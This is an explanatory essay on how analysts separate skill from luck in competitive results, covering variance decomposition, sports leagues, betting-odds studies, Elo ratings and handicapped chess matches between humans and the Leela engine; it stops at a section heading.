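# Skill and Luck in Competitive Outcomes

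## How skill and luck are separated in results

Analysts divide the results of competition into skill and luck. Skill is whatever in a competitor raises expected results and persists from one contest to the next. Luck is the part of a result that skill does not explain and that does not persist. It includes dice and weather, but also a strong player's off day. Baseball statisticians, economists and investors try to work out how much each part contributes. American courts do too, because the law on betting often depends on whether skill or chance predominates in a game.

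Results that depend almost entirely on luck or on skill are easy to recognise. In *The Success Equation* (2012), Michael Mauboussin describes a lottery drawing in which 110 people won second prize, nearly all of them with numbers from fortune cookies made in one factory. He contrasts these winners with Marion Tinsley, a checkers champion who lost seven games in forty-five years. In most competitions both luck and skill matter, and a single result gives very little evidence of how much each contributed.

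The most intelligent people mostly do not run the biggest firms, dominate the markets or hold high office, though one might expect them to if intelligence helps with almost everything. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the careers of 1.3 million Swedish men to their military test scores at age 18. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five had scored in the top 5%. Finance professionals earned more on average than the doctors, lawyers and engineers in the data, without particularly high scores. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the same kind of test for 59,000 Swedish men. According to the abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), average ability stops rising above €60,000 a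 year, at about one standard deviation over the mean, and the top 1% of earners score slightly below the group just beneath them. The evidence for government is thinner, but Linköping University (2023) reports in its account of the same study that differences in prestige among professions such as doctor, judge and member of parliament have no relation to cognitive ability.

*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the plateau study, reports the opposite pattern, in which the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. The Swedish executives also come disproportionately from the top of the range, with 17% of them in the top 4%. Adams and colleagues cite a higher American estimate, in which 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended schools whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1%. Intelligence clearly helps, but it remains puzzling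 how many people at the top are merely bright and how many brighter people never get there.

One explanation is that humans differ rather little in ability, so even the cleverest person has only a modest edge over a capable rival. Another is that results in markets, firms and governments are noisy, so a real edge often fails to show. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) gives the noise explanation its strongest form. In its simulation, the most talented people almost never reach the highest success because luckier, mediocre people overtake them. The simulation is a toy model that uses no data on real careers, so it shows only that noise could produce such a pattern.

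Ability and success may be loosely linked among humans because people differ little in ability, or because noise limits how much ability can help. The two explanations predict different results for an agent far above the human range, which is why the question arises in debates about advanced AI. If human differences are simply small, such an agent should win far more often than any person does, but if noise is the obstacle, extra ability soon stops improving its results.

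### Variance and the chance benchmark

Variance is a measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads. To get it, take each number's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in the original units. Analysts of skill and luck work with variance because the variances of independent quantities add up, while their standard deviations do not. Suppose that each team's winning percentage equals its true strength plus a random deviation, and that strong teams are no luckier than weak ones. Then:

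variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Neither term on the right is observable, but probability theory gives the luck term through a chance benchmark, which is the spread of results that would appear if all competitors were equally skilled. In a league of equal teams, every game is a coin flip. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one flip has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of *n* flips has a variance of 0.25/*n*. Subtracting that from the variance of the actual winning percentages gives the estimate for skill.

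Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, used simulation to check the formula for the spread in wins expected from luck alone. He simulated 1,000 seasons of the real baseball schedule with thirty identical teams, using a random number to decide each game. The standard deviation averaged 6.35 wins in his simulated seasons, compared with the 6.36 that the formula gives for 162 games.

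Dividing the remainder by the total gives skill's share of variance, which is the fraction of the spread in results that differences in skill account for in a given group over a given number of contests. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017) computed a coefficient of this kind for 198 sports leagues in 84 countries in *Luck is Hard to Beat*. The share describes a whole league, so a share of 69% does not mean that any one team won 69% of its games through skill.

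### A worked example

In a hypothetical league, winning percentages have a standard deviation of 0.070 over 162 games. The baseball analyst Tom Tango used these numbers for the major leagues, as Phil Birnbaum explains in a passage reproduced in the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014). The total variance is 0.070², or 0.0049. Luck contributes 0.25/162, or 0.00154. That leaves 0.00336 for skill, which is a standard deviation of 0.058 and about 69% of the total variance.

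If the same teams played shorter seasons, their strengths would be the same, so the skill variance would stay at 0.00336 and only the luck term would change.

| Games | Luck variance | Skill variance | Skill's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 0.00154 | 0.00336 | 69% |
| 74 | 0.00338 | 0.00336 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.01563 | 0.00336 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00336 | 1% |

For the same teams playing the same sport, results therefore depend mostly on skill over a season but almost entirely on luck in a single game. Saying that an activity is "70% skill" is meaningless without the number of contests.

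Tango estimates a team's true strength by adding 74 imaginary games, the break-even number, to its record and counting half of them as wins. A 100–62 team becomes 137–99, a winning percentage of .581, or about 94 wins in a full season. The other six wins were probably luck. Birnbaum found algebraically that 74 is correct whether the team has played 8 games or 162, because luck variance is inversely proportional to the number of games. The real record should therefore gain weight in proportion to its length, and adding a fixed 74 games has that effect.

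Errors creep in easily at this stage, even among specialists. Palmer concludes that luck contributes "about equally as skill" to a regular season, but he is comparing standard deviations, roughly 9 wins for skill and 6.4 for luck. Squared, those figures are 81 and 40, and skill's share is two thirds. Gelman, in *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill* (2025), compared an observed standard deviation of 0.18 over 30 basketball games with a benchmark of 0.09, squared the ratio, and called skill four times as important as luck. The 0.18 already includes luck, though. With luck taken out the ratio is three to one, and skill's share is three quarters. (Gelman did warn that he might be getting tangled.)

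### Share, return and ceiling

People often confuse skill's share of variance with two other quantities. The return to skill is how much the expected result improves for a given increase in skill. The ceiling is the expected result of a competitor with unlimited skill.

In the invented league, a team one standard deviation better than average can expect to win about 56% of its games, whether the season has 162 games or 16. But skill's share falls from 69% in the longer season to 18% in the shorter one. Studies of intelligence show something similar. Brown et al. (2021) found that ability in youth accounts, on average, for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variance in various later outcomes, a small to moderate share. Yet they found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped being beneficial.

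For the ceiling, imagine a game in which a fair coin settles one round in five and skill settles the rest. A perfect player wins all of the skill rounds and half of the coin rounds, which makes 80% + 10% = 90%. No amount of further ability will improve on that. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, built a statistical model around this idea. The probability that a player beats an opponent who is weaker by an amount *s* is

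p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

The parameter α is the fraction of games that a coin toss decides, so the better player's chance of winning cannot exceed 1 − α/2. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance rises as the skill gap widens. Jerdee and Newman measure the gap in levels, where one level is the gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time in a game without the coin toss. The formula gives the following results for a few gaps.

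| Levels ahead of opponent | Wins, no coin | Wins, coin in one round of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Results among people of similar ability can fit either a low ceiling on the better player's win rate or no ceiling at all. For example, when players are one level apart, the better player wins 68% of the time, which would fit a game where a coin toss decides every fifth round. It would also fit a game of pure skill where the win rate rises slightly more slowly with the skill gap, and an unlimited player would win every time. To tell the two games apart, an observer needs contests between very unequal players. Jerdee and Newman found little evidence of a coin-toss component in most of their data on sports and games.

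Authors define "returns to skill" differently. *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018) uses it for the fraction of the uncertainty about a result that disappears once one knows who is playing. The paper rightly rejects a single scale running from luck to skill. Tic-tac-toe has little of either, while poker has a great deal of both, since chance dominates any one hand and nobody has yet found the limit of good play.

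### Restriction of range and persistence

Restriction of range is the weakening of a correlation when the people in a study differ little on the trait in question. If the gaps in strength between teams in the invented league shrink by half, the skill variance drops to a quarter of its former value, to 0.00084, and skill's share over 162 games falls from 69% to 35%, although the rules and the value of being good at the game have not changed. Jerdee and Newman use chess as an example. It has many levels of play, but a world-class tournament contains few of them because everyone there is already a master. Company boards and electorates also choose from a preselected pool, so low correlations among the people they choose are weak evidence that ability does not matter.

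Persistence, the tendency of those who did well in one period to do well in the next, is the other main sign of skill, and it needs no coin-flip benchmark. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests for it on FanDuel, a site where people pay to enter contests between imaginary teams of real athletes. FanDuel part-funded the work and had an obvious interest in a finding of skill, but exercised no editorial control. The paper plots each player's winning fraction in the first half of a season against the same player's fraction in the second half. The points would form a shapeless cloud around one half if results were pure luck, and lie along the diagonal if they were pure skill. The paper measures skill as 1 − B/A, where A is the variance along the diagonal and B the variance across it, so the value runs from 0 for pure luck to 1 for pure skill.

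This measure is closely related to the subtraction method. If skill holds steady and everyone plays the same number of games, A is the luck variance of half a season plus twice the skill variance, and B is just that luck variance. Half a season has twice the luck variance of a full one, so the measure equals skill's share of the variance over the full season. A disagreement between the two methods is therefore a sign that some assumption has failed.

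### What can go wrong

The Power Rank (2020), a sports-analytics site, reports conflicting evidence about three-point shooting in professional basketball. Its chance benchmark attributes 78% of the variance between players to skill. If that were right and shooting skill were constant, last season's percentages should have a correlation of about 0.78 with this season's and account for about 61% of their variance, but they account for only 14.5%. Players' skill may change a good deal from year to year, or the benchmark may be too narrow, for instance because some players take much harder shots than others.

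The more familiar problem is that skill changes over time. The subtraction method estimates average strength over a season and does not capture changes within it. Persistence tests are affected more. If competitors improve and decline quickly, the correlation between periods drops, and an analyst who attributes the drop to luck will underrate skill. One remedy is a model in which strength can drift over time, such as the one that Lopez, Matthews and Baumer fitted to betting odds in *How often does the best team win?* (2017). Dropouts also distort persistence tests. Getty and colleagues found that FanDuel players tended to quit after a run of losses, which made those with short records look worse than they were. The researchers corrected for this by discarding every player's last five games.

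Independence can fail in two ways. First, skilled competitors may also get better breaks, as when a good firm attracts lucky introductions. This widens the spread of results, and an analyst who subtracts only the benchmark will attribute all of the extra spread to skill. Second, early results may influence later ones. A chance win brings money or attention, which makes the next win more likely, and after some years the spread is far wider than coin flips would produce, even among equally able competitors. Mauboussin warns that simple models stop working under these conditions, and that the most skilful do not always win. This is probably a bigger problem for careers and companies than for sports. Results in a league also depend on each other, since one team's win is another's loss, and Gelman calls the assumption of independent games "obviously wrong" for that reason. But Palmer's simulation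 included that dependence and still matched the formula almost exactly.

The benchmark for luck may also be wrong. If a third of games end in draws, each worth half a win, the chance variance per game is 0.17, and an analyst who uses the fair-coin value of 0.25 overstates luck by half. The estimate for skill can even come out negative. In his summary of *Luck is hard to beat* (Aoki and colleagues, 2017), Adrian Colyer takes a negative value as a sign of something peculiar in the competition, since results then vary less than luck alone would make them. Uneven schedules inflate the estimate instead. Gilbert and Wells object that the method counts the extra wins a team gets against weak opponents as strength. Some departures from the fair-coin model hardly matter. The luck variance of a team that wins 60% of its games is still 96% of a fair coin's.

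A statistical model treats anything it leaves out as luck. Gelman gives the example of a team that beats a rival with a plan designed for that opponent. The plan took skill, but a model that gives each team a single strength rating records the win as random error.

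## How often the better team wins in league sports

In *The Success Equation*, Michael Mauboussin used Tom Tango's subtraction method to place sports leagues on a continuum from luck to skill. The same method, applied to Palmer's win totals for three North American leagues from about 2010 to 2016, puts skill's share of variance at 87% in the National Basketball Association (NBA), 66% in Major League Baseball (MLB) and 58% in the National Football League (NFL).

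Football comes last mainly because its season is short. An NFL team played 16 games a year in that period, compared with 82 in basketball and 162 in baseball. The next table changes only the number of games and keeps the spread of skill that Palmer's figures imply for each league.

| League | Spread of skill (winning percentage) | Skill's share, 16 games | 82 games | 162 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
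| NBA | .148 | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| NFL | .146 | 58% | 87% | 93% |
| MLB | .055 | 16% | 50% | 66% |

Over seasons of equal length, results reflect skill as much in football as in basketball, and far less in baseball. Ranking sports by their actual season results is therefore a poor guide to how much skill matters in a single game. Measuring how often the better team wins also requires knowing which team is better, and 16 games are too few to establish that.

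### What the betting odds imply

In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer estimated team strength from bookmakers' odds instead of results. The odds give a probability for every game that reflects injuries, location and other public information, whereas a result shows only who won. The data cover about 55,000 regular-season games in the NBA, the NFL, MLB and the National Hockey League (NHL), more than 99% of those played from 2006 to 2016 (one season fewer for football).

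Converting betting odds into win probabilities requires removing the bookmaker's margin. In the paper's example, a bet on the Chicago Cubs breaks even if they win 55.9% of the time, and a bet on their opponents, the Arizona Diamondbacks, breaks even at 46.1%. These add up to 102% because of the margin, so dividing each by 1.02 gives win probabilities of 54.8% and 45.2%.

This approach depends on the odds being accurate. Lopez and colleagues sorted each league's games into ten equal groups by implied probability and compared expected with actual home wins in each group. They found no significant mismatch in any league, so they treated the odds as the true probabilities. On average, though, the odds overstated home wins in all four leagues. In the NBA, they implied that home teams would win 61.5% of games, but home teams won 59.5%. Part of the gap may be due to the bookmaker's margin. A bias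 towards home teams would mostly distort the estimate of home advantage and have little effect on the estimates of team strength.

The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds of a home win = home team's strength − visitors' strength + home advantage + error for that game

In the model, a team's strength can change every week: last week's value is multiplied by a number close to 1, and a random shock is added. Between seasons the multiplier is much lower, from 0.54 in the NHL to 0.69 in the NFL, so a good team loses a third to a half of its lead over the average team by the next season. The paper suggests the draft as one cause, since the weakest teams tend to choose new players first.

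The leagues differ most in how unequal their teams are. The standard deviation of team strength is 0.66 in the NBA, 0.56 in the NFL, 0.25 in the NHL and 0.18 in MLB. A team with a strength of 1.0 would beat an average team 73% of the time at a neutral site. The strongest team in the data, the 2007 New England Patriots, reached 1.91, which implies winning 87% of such games.

For each league, Lopez and colleagues then drew a season, a week and two teams at random, calculated the stronger team's chance of winning, and repeated this 1,000 times.

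| League | Better team's median chance, neutral site | Neutral games with a favourite above 75% | Home team's chance against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 27% | 62.0% |
| NFL | 64% | 20% | 58.9% |
| NHL | 57% | almost none | 55.5% |
| MLB | 56% | almost none | 54.0% |

In hockey and baseball, playing at home is worth almost as much as being the better team.

"Better" here means the team that the betting market would favour, so the figures inherit any mistakes the market makes. Other data provide a rough check for basketball. In *Luck is hard to beat*, Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo estimated the strength of NBA teams from points scored and facts about their players, such as salaries. By their estimate, the better team won 64% of games between 2012 and 2016. This is close to the 67% from the odds, although the 64% is an average over actual games and the 67% is a median over random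 pairings.

A best-of-seven playoff series only slightly improves the better team's chances when its edge is small. If games are independent, a team with a 56% chance of winning each game wins the series 63% of the time, while a team with a 67% chance wins it 83% of the time. The 56% team would need a series of more than 60 games to reach 83%, and it would win a best-of-75 series about 85% of the time. Lopez and colleagues found a similar length with a fuller simulation of a 16-team knockout tournament, in which the stronger team had home advantage in each round. By their measure of how closely the finishing order followed team strength, baseball needed series of about 75 games in every round to match the NBA's playoffs.

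Palmer simulated baseball championships using teams with a realistic spread of strength. The best of 30 teams finished first in 40% of seasons without playoffs. When eight teams made the playoffs, the best team nearly always qualified but won the title in only 22% of seasons. Similarly, in real seasons from 1995, when baseball added a wild-card round, to the time of his article, the team with the best record won the World Series about one year in five.

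### Four sports in 84 countries

The betting study covers four wealthy leagues with unusual rules, while Aoki and colleagues studied 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball. Their skill coefficient is also skill's share of variance, calculated from final points. Their benchmark for chance accounts for home advantage and for draws in soccer. For each season, they also simulated a league of equal teams many times to find the range in which the coefficient would fall 95% of the time by luck alone.

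Basketball had the highest coefficients, followed by volleyball, soccer and handball. All the basketball leagues and 99% of the volleyball seasons fell outside the chance range. About 7% of soccer seasons and 18% of handball seasons did not, so pure luck could account for their final tables. (The paper's introduction claims this for most handball leagues, which its own count contradicts.)

The ranking of the sports is probably more reliable than the individual values. Aoki and colleagues put the NBA above 0.95 in every season, while Palmer's win totals give about 0.87 by nearly the same formula. The reason for the difference is unclear.

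They also asked how many teams they would have to remove from a league before it looked random. They removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated, and repeated this until the coefficient fell within the chance range. In Spain's first division, they had to remove only 3.2 of the 20 teams on average, nearly always including Real Madrid and Barcelona. In the NBA, they had to remove between 17 and 25 of the 30. Aoki and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the remaining Spanish league as essentially a random shuffle. Removing teams by their final points removes lucky and unlucky teams as well as strong and weak ones, and a test on fewer teams is worse at detecting the differences that remain.

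### What moves a sport along the continuum

Aoki and colleagues explain their ranking of the sports by the number of scoring events. A soccer match has 2.62 goals on average, so one lucky goal can decide it, whereas a weak basketball team would need luck on many baskets. If a team has a small edge on every attempt, its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. By this rule, an NBA favourite with a 67% chance of winning over four quarters would win a one-quarter game only about 59% of the time, which is close to the figure for hockey. In baseball, Palmer estimates that the typical difference between the two sides on the day is worth about one run, while luck has a standard deviation of more than four runs.

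Handball does not fit this explanation. Two good teams often score more than fifty goals between them, yet handball ranked below soccer. Shorter seasons or more evenly matched teams might be the reason, but the coefficient does not separate their effects from those of the game itself.

The number of contests has the same effect as the number of scoring events. Getty and colleagues show this for fantasy sports by calculating their persistence measure for groups of FanDuel players who had entered at least a given number of contests. Skill reached the halfway mark on the measure when that minimum was about 5 contests in fantasy basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. Choosing a team takes some skill, since real players' line-ups beat randomly generated ones 68% of the time in hockey and 95% in basketball.

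The third influence is the spread of talent. Getty and colleagues point out that luck plays a larger role in a tournament that separates players by level than in one that mixes them, because players at the same level are closer in skill. Team size may also matter. Palmer suggests that a single star makes a big difference in basketball because so few players are on the court.

Leagues also write rules to keep their teams evenly matched, such as the draft. The NFL schedule gives teams that finished high in their division some extra games against other high finishers. In fantasy sports, a similar rule could in theory leave only luck to separate the entrants. FanDuel gives every entrant the same budget and sets a price for each athlete. If each price exactly matched the athlete's expected points, all line-ups that used the full budget would be equally good. In practice, skilled entrants win by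 spotting athletes whose price is too low.

Getty and colleagues also applied their measure to the real leagues, and most scored close to their fantasy versions. Professional football scored much nearer to pure skill than they expected from 16 games and limited scoring, and they had no explanation. The wide gaps in quality between NFL teams probably explain some of this, but they can't explain all of it, because Palmer's win totals reflect the same gaps and luck still accounts for 42% of the variance.

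### Rounds that depend on each other

The square-root rule assumes that each point or round is independent, but in real matches one round can affect the next. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, measured the effects of this dependence in Counter-Strike, a video game in which two teams of five play short rounds. Teams buy weapons with money from earlier rounds, so the winner of one round often starts the next better armed. In September 2023 the game's publisher cut professional matches from 30 regulation rounds to 24. Parshakov studied the first half, which went from 15 rounds to 12 and cannot end early.

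Under the old rules, 20.5% of first halves ended 8–7 one way or the other. Independent rounds would have produced 38.2%. One team won 12 or more of the 15 rounds in 16.2% of halves, four times as often as independence implies. Parshakov converts this excess of lopsided scores into an effective number of rounds:

effective rounds = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With an estimated correlation of 0.074 between any two rounds, fifteen rounds provide as much information as about 7.35 independent ones, and twelve provide as much as 6.60. Cutting a fifth of the rounds therefore removes only about a tenth of the information. The ability to separate strong teams from weak ones should fall by about 5%, compared with 11% if the rounds were independent.

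The actual fall was 10% from 2022 to 2025, which is statistically compatible with the prediction, but 35% in the ten months around the change, which is far too large to fit it. A new game engine arrived at the same time as the shorter format. It altered the weapons and the in-game economy, and the advantage of starting on the defending side disappeared. Parshakov acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of fewer rounds from that of the changes to the game.

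The correlation may be too high. Parshakov compares halves with similar gaps in the teams' ratings, but ratings miss factors such as how well a team knows a particular map. If one side was stronger that day, its long run of wins inflates the estimated dependence between rounds. Some dependence is almost certain, though, because of the way teams buy weapons, and other sports probably have some too. If an injury lasts through a playoff series, for instance, the later games add less evidence about which team is normally better, so even 75 baseball games might not be enough.

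Evidence from other sports is mixed on whether longer contests favour the better side. Parshakov cites calculations for tennis in which the weaker player wins 20% of matches in a short format called Fast4, 13% over three sets and 10% over five. He also cites a study of beach volleyball, where cutting the group stage from three matches per team to two had no detectable effect on how often favourites won.

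### The teams or the sport

A league's place on the continuum depends as much on its teams as on its sport. Soccer has the same rules in Spain, England and Brazil, but Aoki and colleagues report coefficients of about 0.80 for the Spanish first division, 0.77 for the English and 0.63 for the Brazilian. Without its two richest clubs, the Spanish league would move a long way towards the luck end.

The estimates from betting odds have the same problem, though less obviously. Lopez and colleagues define a team's strength by its effect on the chance of winning. The wide spread they find in the NBA could mean that basketball teams differ more in ability than baseball teams do, or that the same difference in ability produces more wins in basketball. Either would produce the same odds. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a measure of ability that does not come from results, or a change to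 the contest that left the teams unchanged. The Counter-Strike reform came close to being such a change, but it also came with a new game engine.

The sport almost certainly matters too. Aoki and colleagues studied 42 basketball leagues and 80 soccer leagues, and the greater inequality among basketball clubs around the world is unlikely to be unrelated to the sport itself. Longer seasons may explain part of the difference, but a game with dozens of baskets also gives the stronger side more chances to pull ahead.

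All of these figures would be higher if the teams were less evenly matched. The better baseball team wins only 56% of the time because major-league teams are so close in strength. The strongest baseball team in the betting data would win about 74% of games against the weakest at a neutral site, though the two may come from different seasons. Either of them would presumably beat a school team almost every time.

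## Chess results among humans and against engines

Professional leagues rarely match very unequal sides, but chess now provides many such games because computer programs called engines play far better than any human. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, yet the stronger player often fails to win.

Gilbert and Wells explain how luck can affect a game with no random elements, using the example of a game in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit at that position in pi. Nobody can work out the answer in time, so the second player has to guess. Chess positions are also too complicated to calculate fully, so players choose many moves after a partial analysis, and whether the lines they skipped turn out well is partly luck.

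Even elite players sometimes blunder. In a 2026 tournament, Praggnanandhaa, one of India's leading grandmasters, was winning an endgame when he moved a bishop and allowed checkmate on the next move, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Total Chess 2026* (2026). Form also varies over longer periods. Gukesh Dommaraju lost 75 rating points in the 19 months after he became world champion, according to *Gukesh's struggle not a surprise for Niemann* (The Indian Express, 2026).

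Opening preparation adds another source of variation. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains that players study opening moves for months before a title match, knowing that most of this work will never come up. A player who gets a prepared line can gain a lot of time on the clock. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa surprised Wei Yi in the opening and was nearly 50 minutes ahead by move 13. Wei Yi still drew, and The Indian Express' *Candidates Tournament* (2026) calls the draw the default outcome at the elite level.

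Draws were once much rarer. In the 1886 match that produced the first world champion, 75% of games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the change to greater skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

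expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not the chance of winning. A player who averages 0.64 over 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72.

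The formula helps gauge the size of upsets and slumps. Based on his ratings, Gukesh after his slump would score about 39% against the player he was when he won the title. In April 2026 Harika Dronavalli, rated 2470, beat Awonder Liang, rated 2718. The Bridge's *Harika Dronavalli stuns world No 24 Awonder Liang at Grenke Freestyle Open* (2026) describes the result as unexpected, but her expected score was 0.19, so results like this should be fairly common. The ratings are only a rough guide here because they are for standard chess and this event used shuffled starting positions. In one data set, past scores predicted only 1.8% of the variance in the results of individual chess games.

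### Luck and levels in Jerdee and Newman's model

The Elo formula assumes that a sufficiently strong player would win every time. In Jerdee and Newman's model, some luck can remain at any level of skill, as if a coin toss decided a fraction α of games:

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

When α is 0 and β is 1, this model is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and Elo ratings are essentially a version of it that is updated after each game. Jerdee and Newman assume that competitors' scores follow a bell curve with a variance of ½. The gap between two randomly chosen competitors then has a variance of 1, so a gap of 1 is typical, and β equals the number of levels between typical opponents. One level, which gives the stronger player a 73% chance of winning, is about 174 Elo points.

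To fit the model, Jerdee and Newman assume in advance that all values of α are equally likely and that very large values of β are less likely. They then average over the combinations of α, β and scores, weighting each by how well it explains the results. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a gap of 1.

| Data | Levels (β) | Luck (α) | Better side wins at a typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
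| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| High-school friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Hiring between computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Captive mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Captive hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

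In the social hierarchies, a "win" is an interaction that shows higher standing. A student wins when another student names them as a friend and they don't name that student back. A university department wins when another hires its doctoral graduate. Among animals, the winner is the one that dominates an encounter. These hierarchies have far more levels than the games do. Jerdee and Newman suspect that people prefer to play and watch contests between well-matched opponents, whereas a hyena may face a much weaker one.

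In Jerdee and Newman's data, soccer appears less random than basketball, the reverse of the ranking from league tables in 84 countries. The soccer data come from national teams, which presumably differ more in strength than NBA clubs. Jerdee and Newman also removed draws, which raises the stronger side's winning rate. The figure for chess also depends on who was playing. The best and worst players in the online sample are only 4.2 levels apart, or about 730 Elo points, while Carlsen, rated about 2,800, is more than eight levels above a player rated 1,300.

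The values of α for games are also very uncertain, because between near-equals many levels with a lot of luck produce the same results as few levels with none. Near a gap of zero the curve is almost straight, and the better player's chance is roughly

p ≈ 1/2 + (1 − α) × β × gap / 4

Results between near-equals can be used to estimate only the product (1 − α) × β, not α and β separately. For example, the product stays the same if the number of levels doubles and a coin toss decides half of all games instead of none.

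| Gap | β = 1.17, no coin | β = 2.34, coin decides half of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 76% | 71% |
| 4 | 99% | 75% |

The two games look identical at small gaps and completely different at large ones. A wrong assumption about luck can be very misleading. When Jerdee and Newman forced α to zero, their estimate for the mice fell from 26.5 levels to 2.1, close to the values for sports, because upsets previously attributed to chance now counted as evidence that the mice were evenly matched.

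### Engines against humans

Engines provide the large skill gaps that human chess lacks. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that the grandmaster scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, in a match without a handicap. That is the expected score for a player rated 400 points below their opponent.

Engines have since improved so much that an ordinary match against a human barely measures the gap in strength. By the Elo formula, an engine 1,000 points stronger than its opponent scores 99.7%, and one 1,500 points stronger scores 99.98%. Telling those two engines apart would take thousands of games. A handicap makes the result informative again, so volunteers have built versions of Leela that start without one of their pieces. The table gives some results; in blitz games each player has only a few minutes.

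| Missing piece | Opponent | Pace | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly blitz | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly blitz | 9.5 of 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5 of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Blitz | 8.5 of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14 of 16 |
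| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22 of 31 |
| Queen (opponent gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Blitz | 14 of 34 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but by the time Leela faced Liang, its developers had trained a neural network specifically for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to this network. Leela's result against Lenderman was already a large advance on earlier engines. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares it with the best previous result against grandmasters at that pace, in which the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

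Thinking time matters a great deal when a human plays an engine that gives up a piece. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, had an hour per game against the engine Leela, which started without a knight, and he won two games, lost one and drew five. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes this result from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on Leela's handicap versions. In the same discussion, Kaufman reports that Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura also lost heavily in blitz with an extra knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). He did better with an extra rook but still lost by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

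The most careful test took place at a chess club in Jerusalem, where the organisers offered prize money and ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. In blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it performed at 2909 with the same handicap. Slower games therefore lowered its performance by almost 600 points, although it played quickly at both time controls.

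A player with an extra rook should win with correct play, so Leela can score only when its opponents make mistakes. All five human winners in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, while some players with 90–92% accuracy lost. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. Such oversights largely cancel out between equally strong players and look like luck, but they nearly always favor an engine that rarely errs and punishes most mistakes.

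At the largest handicap in the table, Leela starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat Leela at this handicap over a series of blitz games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, achieved a winning score, and he had a losing record on his first day.

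People who work on Leela report most of these results, and many of the games were casual. Players may also learn to exploit a particular version. The blog post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win with an opening line some 250 years old. Kaufman's own estimates are more modest than the blitz scores. In slow games, he expects a player rated about 2600 to score evenly against Leela when given an extra knight, and one rated about 2400 when given an extra rook.

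### Engines against each other and the ceiling

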